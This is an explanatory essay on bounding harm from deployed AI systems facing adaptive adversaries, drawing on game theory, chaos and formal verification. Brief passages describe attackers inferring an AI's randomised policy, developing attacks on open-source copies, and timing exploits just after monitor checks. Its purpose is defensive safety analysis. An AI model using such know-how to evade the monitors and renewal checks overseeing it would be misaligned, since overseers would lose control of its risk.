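Even if a developer keeps the probabilities secret, an intruder may be able to infer them by watching the AI. Suppose the intruder wants to know whether the AI guards A on 90% of days or on half of them, because B is the better target in the first case and A in the second. If the AI makes a fresh draw each day, the intruder can watch for 13 days and conclude that the policy is 90/10 if the AI guarded A on at least ten of them, and 50/50 otherwise. This rule is wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever policy is in use.

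Smaller differences take longer to detect. Telling a 60/40 policy from an even one takes about 270 days at the same reliability. But this intruder doesn't need to tell them apart, since A is the better target under both. To pick a gate, the intruder only needs to learn whether the guard is at A on more or less than two-thirds of days.

If the same software schedules guards independently at 13 sites, a group of intruders can collect 13 observations in one morning instead of over 13 days. An intruder with a copy of the software can run it at home as often as necessary, and the defender never sees the failed attempts. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary this way, and they warn that attackers could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

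Changing the policy regularly limits how much anyone can learn about each version, but the rule for changing it is also part of the policy. If the AI flips a coin every Monday to choose which of two gates to guard that week, it will guard each gate about equally often over the year, but anyone who looks on Monday will know where the guard will be until Sunday.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

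A fixed policy also makes the adversary's task easier because it doesn't adapt to what the adversary does. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that once one side's policy is fixed, finding the best response to it becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. A small neural network is then enough to learn how to exploit that policy.

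This conflicts with the earlier advice to freeze a model so that a harm estimate stays valid. Freezing works if people's reactions depend only on which model is running, but it gives adversaries who are still searching for a weakness more time to find one. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but each update produces a policy that nobody has tested.

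Some theoretical work supports the idea that a learning system is harder to exploit than one with a fixed policy. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied an opponent who knows which learning algorithm a player uses. They proved that no efficient method can find a near-best sequence of replies to one standard algorithm in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes easy if the learning rate is zero, so that the policy never changes.

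This gives little protection in practice, because the proof is about near-best replies in the hardest games, and an intruder needs only a reply that works. Assos and colleagues also cite auctions in which a seller who knows how a buyer learns can capture nearly all the value of the trade, which is more than the seller could get from a buyer who reasoned strategically.

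## How far ahead harm can be bounded in physical and in adaptive systems

A developer who bounds the harm from an AI system has to say how long the bound will hold. In a physical system, the main limit on that time is often how fast small measurement errors grow. When people or programs learn from each other, their behaviour can also change in ways that no measurement of the present would reveal.

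### Weather and planets

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz began studying chaos after rounding errors in his weather simulation led to very different weather, as Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, recount. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially. An error of size δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7. A forecast with a tolerance of Δ therefore lasts for about

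T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose weather errors double every day and a half, which means a Lyapunov time of 2.2 days. If today's measurement error is a hundredth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts about 10 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds five days. The first of these gains agrees with a 2019 estimate by Fuqing Zhang and co-authors that cutting current measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

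For very small errors, the formula overestimates how long a forecast stays accurate. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as gusts grow faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. The gains then add up to a finite limit, which meteorologists usually put at about two weeks.

Machine-learned weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions of Google DeepMind's GraphCast to make its forecasts for 2020 fit the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days, but nobody could have issued them at the time because the adjustments required knowing the later weather.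 The same starting conditions reduced errors by only 21% in another model, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that a machine-learned model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Planetary orbits can be forecast much further ahead. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the inner solar system has a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. By his estimate, errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years, so an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Knowing the position to within 1.5 metres would delay this by only 10 million years.

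A bound on harm can cover a much longer period than a forecast. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next 5 billion years of the planets' orbits about 2,500 times, with slightly different starting positions. In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough to allow a collision with Venus or the Sun. This gives a usable estimate of the chance of disaster over a period about 50 times as long as anyone can forecast the planets' positions. The estimate relies on the laws of motion staying the same throughout, which is reasonable for planets but not for drivers or traders who are still learning.

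### Players who learn from each other

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested whether two players who learn from experience eventually settle into fixed strategies. They randomly generated games in which each player has 50 possible moves. Each player keeps a score for every move. After each round, the player reduces every score by a fraction α, then adds to it what that move would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score. A small α means a long memory, and a large β means small differences in score strongly affect the choice of move.

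If one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memories were short, the players' strategies settled down. If their payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, their strategies cycled or changed chaotically. The most complicated behaviour occurred between these extremes, when players had long memories and moderately opposed interests.

In Galla and Farmer's chaotic games, the chaos is in the players' strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their moves. These probabilities keep changing, whereas the chance of a collision in the planetary simulations was stable even though nobody could forecast the orbits. A move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become common. An estimate of harm from records of a quiet period could miss such a move entirely. Records that covered many bursts might still give a reliable long-run average,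 but collecting them could take longer than the deployment.

Players can sometimes be predicted even when their strategies never settle. Galla and Farmer point out that an observer could learn to predict a cycle, or a simple form of chaos, by looking for similar situations in the past. When many probabilities vary independently, close matches become too rare for this to work. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, but their simulations used only one learning rule.

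Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more than two players. They calculated that the range of conditions under which learning reliably leads to a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. In games where the players' payoffs sum to zero, learning with two players becomes chaotic only in the limit of extremely long memory relative to β, but with three or more it is chaotic over a range of memory lengths.

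Large groups of long-memory players still settle down instead of becoming chaotic if their payoffs rise and fall together. They can reach many different outcomes, depending on where they start. A forecaster may be unable to predict which outcome they will reach, but able to predict their behaviour well once they have reached it.

It is also unclear how well these models describe real groups. The payoffs are random, whereas real institutions often arrange payoffs so that people can coordinate. Games with many players and many moves are too large to simulate, so Sanders and colleagues calculate what happens in the limit of very many moves. Galla and Farmer note that learning parameters fitted to human experiments suggest behaviour near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with only a few moves.

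### How the speed of learning affects the horizon

Chaos can occur even with two players and two moves. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The guard and the intruder at the two gates play a similar game, since the guard wants to be at the same gate as the intruder, who wants to avoid the guard.

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* that learners in games like this can cycle or become mildly chaotic if they react quickly to each other. Each player's best reply gives the opponent a reason to switch. Slower or less decisive learners settle down, although possibly far from the equilibrium. Slower reactions also steadied traffic in the routing model.

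Cheung and Tao calculated how learning speed affects the Lyapunov exponent for a rule called multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a running total for every move and adds ε times the move's latest expected payoff, where ε is the step size. The player then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to e raised to their totals. To detect chaos, Cheung and Tao follow a small cloud of nearly identical starting totals. If its volume grows exponentially, its width must too. In games where the players' opposed interests sufficiently outweigh their shared ones, they prove chaos with a Lyapunov exponent of

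cε²/(2d)

where d is the number of running totals and c is a positive number that depends on the payoffs and on how evenly the players mix their moves. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, d is 4 and c is about 1 near even mixing. As an illustration, a step size of 0.1 then gives an exponent of 0.00125 per round, or a Lyapunov time of 800 rounds. Halving the step size extends this to 3,200 rounds. Because the players also learn half as much per round, the horizon covers only twice as much learning.

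Here the chaos is in the running totals, and large errors in the totals can make little difference to a forecast of the next move. A player shows heads more than 99.99% of the time whether the total for heads is 10 points ahead or 12. But the player will take longer to switch to tails from a 12-point lead, so a forecaster who can't tell the two leads apart may predict the next round accurately and still be wrong about when the switch will come.

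The result also depends on the exact learning rule. A variant called optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it. According to earlier work that Cheung and Tao cite, this variant converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where the original rule is chaotic, but its totals become chaotic in games where both players want the same thing. Developers could use this to choose a more stable rule if they control all the learning programs in a system, but they usually can't choose a competitor's rule.

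### Rational players who can't predict each other

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why it is difficult for more intelligent players to do better than these simple learning rules. Part of the argument, which also appears in the 1996 version of the paper, applies to any method of predicting an opponent who can go left or right. If the opponent goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise, the method is wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time. So no method can learn to predict every possible opponent, and a player has to start with some idea of which strategies are likely.

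Nachbar's theorem shows that reasonable initial beliefs about another player may not be enough to learn to predict that player. Suppose two players each expect the other to use some strategy that depends only on the last ten rounds, and each is willing to learn which one. To make the best use of what they learn, they need strategies that depend on more than ten rounds, so each uses a strategy that the other had ruled out. Allowing for longer memories doesn't help, because the best reply then needs an even longer memory.

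The theorem covers players who choose best replies to their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. It also requires the set of strategies they expect to be "neutral", which roughly means that the set treats both players alike, doesn't depend on their payoffs, and includes simple variants of each strategy in it. Under these conditions, if both players' beliefs let them learn to predict every strategy in the set, at least one player has no best reply in the set. This holds for matching pennies and several other games however patient the players are, and for any game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy if the players are impatient enough. Nachbar claims only that prediction may fail under these conditions, not that failure is likely.

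Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012) reaches a stronger conclusion, which dates from 2001, without restricting the players' beliefs or requiring Bayesian learning. In its version of matching pennies, the players win different prizes depending on how the coins fall, and neither knows exactly how much the other values each prize. Suppose player A, who wants the coins to match, predicts that B will show tails and so shows tails for certain. If B is good at predicting A, B expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

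Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her. For example, if B thinks A will show heads with a probability of 12.7%, her private values for the four prizes must make her two moves equally good at exactly that probability. B's prediction depends on past moves and her initial beliefs, so at any point she could have reached only finitely many predictions. If her values come from a continuous range, the probability that they make her moves equally good at one of these predictions is zero.

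This simple argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young proved that the conclusion also holds for players who plan ahead, provided that several conditions are met:

- The game is a small random variation on a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all require both players to use every move with some probability.
- Chance determines each player's payoffs once, before the first round, and no player observes the other's.
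- Both players are perfectly rational, give at least slightly less weight to later rounds, and learn only from moves they can see.

In that case, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Predicting here means getting the probabilities of the next move approximately right, so randomness in the moves doesn't by itself explain the failure.

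An outside observer may still see regular behaviour. In matching pennies, if each player responds to the other's average past play, their averages approach the equilibrium, even though neither learns to predict the next round. A regulator could use these averages without predicting individual moves, but they don't always determine harm. For example, a guard and an intruder who each choose gate A half the time might always meet or never meet.

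The results are also less discouraging for players who are not perfectly rational. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, cites several simple learning rules that lead to equilibrium in every game with finitely many moves, even if players don't know each other's payoffs. However, Schipper proves that players have a reason to abandon any such rule. A player who knows that an opponent uses one can "teach" the opponent, playing in a way that seems to hurt the teacher at first but makes the opponent adapt to the teacher's advantage. Averaged over all games, the teacher can get at least as much as by committing to a policy first. Players may therefore stop following a rule once they understand it, even if everyone would be predictable if they all followed it.

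### When reactions make the future easier to predict

These results might suggest that an environment is always harder to predict if its members react to each other. The simulations in *Collective motion of predictive swarms* support this for agents that compete for a resource. The agents became unlikely to settle down when they acted on predictions, even if they looked only a little way ahead. According to the paper, the same instability should appear in other systems where strongly connected predictors have conflicting interests.

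When people want to do what everyone else does, their reactions make forecasting easier. A driver who expects others to keep right also keeps right, which confirms what the others expected. It is therefore easy to forecast which side people will use next year without knowing anything about individual drivers. Pangallo and colleagues found that learners in two-player, two-move coordination games settle down quickly, and Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that rational players can learn equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. Nachbar had required players to be able to learn any strategy in the set, whereas Norman requires them to learn only optimal strategies.

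A convention can also end abruptly, though often with plenty of warning. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single day in September 1967, after several years of preparation. A forecast based only on past driving would have failed that day, but newspapers had published the date in advance.

Deliberate regulation can extend the horizon even further. Suppose a deviation, such as excess pressure in a chemical plant, starts at 1% of the dangerous level and doubles every day. Without intervention, it becomes dangerous in less than a week. If an operator removes three-quarters of the excess each day after it has doubled, the deviation halves daily and never becomes dangerous. The operator's reaction makes the system predictable, although an observer might find it hard to forecast which valve the operator will open and when.

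This depends on the reaction being timely. If the operator makes an equally strong correction based on yesterday's reading, the pressure swings above and below normal, and the swings grow by about 22% a day. Forecasts in the retraining example overreacted in the same way, swinging further each round. A regulator can also run out of capacity, as when a bank run requires more lending than the central bank is willing to provide.

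Reactions therefore shorten the horizon mainly when they are strong or delayed, or when each person gains by doing what others don't expect. A developer needs to know which kind of reaction a system will cause before deciding how long a bound on harm can last. A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean little harm, since the pricing algorithms that learned to overcharge customers were also stable.

### Spending a harm budget

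One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world may be too chaotic to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other method of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world. They add that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

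An AI could carry out a plan by predicting a few steps ahead and adjusting as it goes, just as a person can drive across a country without predicting every turn of the wheel. A verifier that cannot make corrections along the way would have to bound the results of the whole plan in advance.

To show how model uncertainty can enter a guarantee, they give a simple rule. Suppose a proof shows that a policy satisfies its safety specification for n steps, as long as the world model is right. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

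(1 − ε)ⁿ

In this rule, ε is the probability that the model is wrong, which may be much higher than the probability of harm, because many of the model's mistakes will be harmless. With one step per day and an ε of 1 in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 97% after 30 days and 69% after a year. Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an ε of about 1 in 36,000.

The limit on ε also has to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. If it holds only for each day separately, the safe general bound is 1 − nε, which is slightly lower, though the difference is tiny over short periods. A much larger problem is that ε may rise. A model that is almost always right about tomorrow's weather will be wrong more often about the weather in three weeks unless it receives new measurements. In a reflexive environment, ε can rise even with perfect measurements, because people are learning about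 the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

A similar calculation applies to harm. Suppose the probability of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 per day and a regulator allows a total probability of 1%. The system reaches this limit after about 1,005 days. Now suppose an adversary finds a weakness after 30 days and raises the daily probability to 1 in 1,000. The first 30 days use up only 0.03 percentage points, but the rest of the allowance lasts less than 10 days, so the system reaches its limit at about day 40. The table gives results for other dates, and for a system that is ten times safer before anyone adapts. All the numbers are illustrative.

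| When the adversary adapts | Limit reached if the initial daily risk is 1 in 100,000 | Limit reached if the initial daily risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 1,005 | Day 10,050 |
| After 300 days | Day 307 | Day 310 |
| After 30 days | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| Before release | Day 10 | Day 10 |

Making the system ten times safer against ordinary accidents adds almost 25 years to how far ahead harm can be bounded if nobody adapts, but at most about three days if somebody adapts within 300 days. Better measurement of a chaotic physical system adds a little time, but more data about ordinary accidents adds practically none when somebody can adapt that soon. A developer would do better to find out how soon someone could adapt and how much damage they could then do.

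### Short guarantees that developers can renew

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. The calculations above support this claim for environments that adapt. But a short guarantee can be useful if the developer renews it before it expires and has a safe way to stop when renewal fails.

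Dalrymple and colleagues suggest finite deployments. Their example of an autonomous car also includes monitors that check, while the car is driving, whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If the monitors show that an assumption is likely to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For example, the main system might need other drivers to leave normal gaps, while the backup only has to stop the car.

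For this to work, developers have to notice a change before it uses up the harm budget. If they check the system weekly, it could run at the higher risk of 1 in 1,000 per day for up to seven days before they notice, adding about 0.7% to the total risk. With monthly checks, it could add 3%, which is three times the harm budget.

Counting accidents is usually too slow. In the earlier example of a self-driving car, dangerous cut-ins became ten times as common and failures a hundred times as common. A fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day would go from 10 cut-ins a day to 100, which its operator would notice on the first day. Failures would go from one every 1,000 days to one every 10 days, so a week could easily pass without any. A renewal check should cover the changes in behaviour that lead to accidents as well as the accidents themselves.

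An adversary may give no such warning. KataGo's own estimates often showed it winning until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a monitor relying on those estimates would have reacted too late. Adversaries who know the renewal schedule can also wait until just after a check to use what they have learned.

Each renewal provides newer information about the risk, but it also adds to the total probability of harm. With a 1% limit on each of twelve monthly deployments, the total probability can reach about 11% over a year. To keep it below 1% for the whole year, a developer would have to limit each month to roughly 0.08%.

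A backup action has to be safe at the moment the system switches to it. A car can usually pull over, but a program that balances a power grid can't just stop, because the grid would still need balancing. If stopping is safe but disruptive, people may trigger it on purpose. Pedestrians who learn that a certain gesture makes every robotaxi pull over could use it to block a street.

Environments adapt at very different speeds, so renewal can keep up with some but not others. Investors took years to trade away much of the profit from published stock predictors, so a quarterly check would have been frequent enough to follow the decline. The selling program in the 2010 crash ran into trouble within minutes, and only an automatic safeguard could react in time. An attacker with a copy of the software can adapt before the first deployment begins. No renewal schedule is fast enough to prevent this,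 so the developer has to assume the higher risk from the start.

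## Bounds that hold whatever other agents do

A developer who can't predict how soon someone will exploit an AI system can still estimate the most harm that others could cause in response to it. This requires listing everything they are able to do and estimating the harm each option would cause, but it doesn't require knowing what they want, what they have learned or how they behaved in the past.

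The lowest harm probability that some policy can guarantee against every response on the list is the minimax value. For the two gates, simple algebra is enough to find it. Unguarded attempts always succeed at A and half the time at the fenced gate, B. If the AI guards A with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − q at A and q/2 at B. To keep harm at or below some level v, the AI therefore needs

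1 − q ≤ v and q/2 ≤ v

The first condition requires q to be at least 1 − v, and the second requires q to be at most 2v. Both can hold only if v is at least one third, and guarding A two-thirds of the time achieves that minimum. An intruder who knows these probabilities gets in a third of the time at either gate.

No other policy guarantees the intruder a lower chance of getting in, because an intruder who tries A a third of the time and B otherwise gets in with probability one third wherever the guard stands. By the minimax theorem, the two sides' best guarantees are equal in every two-player game with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, find this shared value by linear programming, which can handle inequalities like the two above when there are many more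 options.

The bound of one third depends on keeping each day's choice secret. If the intruder foresees the actual choice, he goes to the unguarded gate. Under the two-thirds policy, he then succeeds half the time on the two days out of three when A is guarded and always on the other day, so harm is two-thirds. Always guarding A is best against this intruder and limits harm to one half. Before calculating the bound, a developer therefore has to decide what others might find out.

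### Repeated attempts

The bound on each attempt holds indefinitely, because an intruder who has studied the policy for ten years does no better on his next attempt than someone who learned it this morning. But if the chance of success is one third per attempt, the chance that an intruder gets in at least once in five attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, so the bound is useless for a site that faces many attempts.

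To bound harm over several steps, a verifier treats the situation as a stochastic game, in which the players' actions and chance together determine the next state. Let Vₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps from state s, when the AI minimises this probability and everyone else maximises it. Vₖ(s) is 1 if s is already harmful, and V₀(s) is 0 for every other state. In all remaining cases,

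Vₖ(s) = min over x, max over y, of Σ x(a) y(b) P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here x(a) is the probability that the AI chooses action a, y(b) is the probability that the others choose action b, and the sum runs over all actions and next states s′. The verifier first calculates the values with one step left, uses them to find the values with two steps left, and continues back to the start.

This also deals with part of Trivedi and colleagues' objection to fixed transition probabilities, which was that P changes with the AI's policy because people adapt to it. In the formula, people adapt by changing their choice of b, which the maximum covers, so P can stay fixed. But this works only if adapting changes which of their existing options people choose and doesn't give them new ones.

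We can also use the recursion to see how a barrier changes the total. Suppose the guard arrests anyone who tries the gate where he stands, while an intruder stopped only by the fence gets away and can try again. The table compares this with a site where the intruder can always try again. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Maximum number of attempts | Harm if the intruder can always try again | Harm if the guard makes arrests |
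|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 41% |
| No limit | 100% | 41% |

With arrests, the AI's best policy also depends on how many attempts remain. It should guard A on 67% of days when one attempt is left, but on 60% when two are left, because failing at the fence is then a smaller setback for the intruder. The 41% limit applies to each intruder separately, so if enough of them try, one will eventually get in.

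Physical barriers lower each attempt's chance of success. If unguarded attempts succeed with probability α at A and β at B, the minimax value is αβ/(α + β). Halving the success rate at A gives a bound of 25%, but halving it at B gives 20%. Strengthening B is better, even though B is already the safer gate, because the guard can then spend more time at A. To keep the chance of harm below 1% over five attempts without arrests, each gate would have to stop about 99.6% of unguarded attempts.

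### How verifiers calculate the bound

PRISM-games is a program that checks properties of stochastic games. The user describes the possible states, each player's actions and the probabilities of their outcomes. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two robots cross a grid, and the user asks for the highest probability of reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing that one robot can guarantee, whatever the other does. If there are several other players, the program treats them as a coalition working against the first.

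Working back from the deadline, the program solves a small game like the one at the gates for every state at each step. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) notes that linear programming solves each of these games in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of actions. If there is a deadline, the result is exact. Without one, the program repeats the calculation until the values are close to their limit. It may never reach the limit, because the true value can be an irrational number, as *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) points out. The value of the game with arrests, for example, is √2 − 1.

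All of this assumes that the user knows the transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models that give only a range for each probability. It adds a player called "nature", which picks the worst values for the AI within those ranges. If tests show only that the fence fails between 40% and 60% of the time, nature picks 60%. The AI should then guard A on 62.5% of days, and the bound rises from 33% to 37.5%.

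This method is practical only if the ranges are independent of each other. He and Parker note that more complicated descriptions of uncertainty often make the calculation intractable, even with a single player.

Cars and aircraft move continuously, so engineers use a related method called Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability. It identifies the backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines this tube as the set of states from which a worst-case disturbance will drive the system into a failure set within a given time, whatever the controller does. According to *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), the disturbance can include gusts of wind, hostile agents and errors in the model, such as friction the engineers left out.

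Suppose two cars travel in the same lane at 20 metres per second. The car in front can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and needs 25 metres to stop. The AI's car can brake at up to 6 and needs 33.3 metres. If the AI reacts instantly, it can avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than 8.3 metres, whatever the driver in front does. Every smaller gap at these speeds is inside the tube. With a reaction time of one second, the gap would have to be more than 28.3 metres.

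For more complicated motion, engineers calculate a value function V(x, t), the smallest safety margin that will occur between time t and the deadline if both sides act optimally from state x. A state with V at or below zero is unsafe. The calculation works backwards in time, using the rate

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

where u is the AI's control, d is the disturbance, f gives the resulting motion and ∇V describes how the margin changes with the state. In this order, the disturbance reacts to the AI's current control but can't foresee later ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes this as an instantaneous informational advantage, which makes the bound conservative.

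*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also stresses the need to specify what each side knows about the other's decisions. This makes no difference for the two cars, because braking hard is the worst the driver in front can do whatever either driver knows. At the gates, the same information advantage raises the minimax value from one third to one half.

### Poker and patrols

The best-known success of this approach is in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In 2015, Michael Bowling and co-authors published a strategy for it with an exploitability of about 0.001 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. An opponent who knew the whole strategy and replied perfectly would gain only about one big blind per thousand hands more than if both sides played perfectly. Someone who played against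 it 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be statistically confident of having beaten it.

Like KataGo, Bowling's program learned by playing against itself. But it updated its strategy for every situation the rules allow, whereas KataGo learned mainly from positions that came up in its own games. The researchers could then calculate the best possible reply to the program's strategy and measure exactly how much that reply would win. This was possible because the game has only about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations where a player must decide, far fewer than the number of positions in Go. Even so, the computation took 4,800 processor cores 68 days.

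Randomised patrols resemble the two gates more closely. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Coast Guard introduced a related program, PROTECT, for its patrols in the port of Boston in 2011 and later extended it to other ports. PROTECT's developers compared the Boston schedules with earlier ones that people had drawn up, and a team of mock attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent.

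This is evidence of how the patrols look to someone planning an attack, but it doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, because real attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. The schedules also aren't pure minimax policies, since both programs rely on estimates of what attackers would gain or lose at each target, and PROTECT also assumes a particular pattern of human error in how attackers choose. Their guarantees are therefore weaker against attackers who have other motives or make other mistakes.

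### Human behaviour as a set of possibilities

Guaranteed-safe AI can apply the same idea to people through adversarial nondeterminism, in which the verifier checks every behaviour that a model allows. For example, the model might allow a pedestrian to stand still, walk or run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second, without assigning probabilities to these behaviours.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this partly because people can inspect such a model. An engineer can check whether 10 metres per second is a reasonable limit much more easily than whether a neural network correctly imitates pedestrians. They add that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

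A developer can use different kinds of model for different parts of the same system. At one extreme, Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety specifications that must hold in every possible world, so the developer needs no world model. They suggest this might be possible for a system's sensors but not for its dealings with people.

Imprecise probability uses probabilities where they are known and assumes the worst case only where they aren't, because assuming the worst case everywhere would make most bounds too high to be useful. It represents a belief by a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines the expected reward under such a belief as the lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set. The corresponding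 figure for harm is its highest probability across those distributions.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, but nobody knows how often other drivers will be aggressive. On a dry day, the probability of an accident is 0.1% if they are gentle and 0.5% if they are aggressive. In the rain, it is 0.2% or 2%. These illustrative figures lead to three different estimates:

| Assumption | Probability of an accident |
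|---|---|
| 20% chance of rain, 10% chance of aggressive drivers | 0.19% |
| 20% chance of rain, drivers as harmful as possible | 0.8% |
| Weather and drivers both as harmful as possible | 2% |

The second figure holds however drivers adapt, as long as the accident rates are right and it rains on only 20% of days. The first fails if drivers learn to exploit the car. The third is needlessly pessimistic because it assumes worst-case weather as well as worst-case drivers.

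*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites a result that acting on the worst distribution in the set follows from natural axioms about preferences. Infra-Bayesian probability develops this idea further. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each element of an infra-Bayesian belief has an offset as well as a probabilistic part. The offset records the value at stake in situations the agent has since ruled out, so that new evidence doesn't make the agent abandon a plan that was best from the start.

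*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by Dalrymple (davidad), proposed using infra-Bayesian world models to check powerful AI systems. According to a comment on this early draft, the set of models must be pessimistic enough that, for any dangerous plan, at least one model exposes the danger, but it must also keep enough ordinary probability for useful plans to pass. For example, a policy shouldn't fail because the heat in a room could, in principle, gather in one corner. The commenter adds that most of the difficulty lies in finding such a set, and that a small working example should be possible if the idea is sound.

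An agent can also learn which credal set is correct. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It compares the agent's total reward with the best worst-case reward the agent could have guaranteed had it known the set. It proves that the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This still allows large losses early on, when the agent knows least. The developer of a system that could cause serious harm on its first day would therefore also need a safe starting policy.

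### Moves missing from the model

A minimax bound covers only the moves in the model. Suppose the developer forgot to model a third gate, C, which has a fence like the one at B. The calculated bound is still one third, but an intruder who goes to C gets in half the time. If the developer adds C, the AI should guard A on 60% of days and B and C on 20% each, and the bound rises to 40%.

Ranges for the probabilities don't help with this problem. He and Parker's method requires each transition either to be impossible throughout or to have a probability with a lower limit above zero, so the modeller must decide which events are impossible before the calculation begins. Bowling could be sure that his list of moves was complete because it came from the rules of poker, but his result doesn't cover an opponent who cheats, for example by marking the cards.

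Longer lists make the calculation harder. If each of ten road users can be in any of 1,000 combinations of position and speed, the ten together can be in any of 10³⁰ combinations. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* trains a neural network to approximate the value function instead of calculating it at every point. This makes larger problems manageable, but the result is a true bound only if someone proves how large the network's errors can be.

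Guarding against the worst case may also rule out everything useful. In the two-car example, the AI can keep a gap of more than 8.3 metres if nobody else enters its lane. If the model allows a driver in the next lane to cut in 2 metres ahead and brake hard, the AI can't guarantee safety at that speed whenever a car is beside it. It could satisfy the specification only by avoiding traffic or driving very slowly. Removing the cut-in from the model would restore a useful bound, but that bound wouldn't cover cut-ins, which do happen on real roads.

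### The dispute over sound approximations

Critics doubt that anyone can build a model that covers every danger and still gives a useful bound. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof based on a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also points out that parts of reality are unknown. For example, biologists don't understand human biology well enough to prove that a new DNA sequence is safe.

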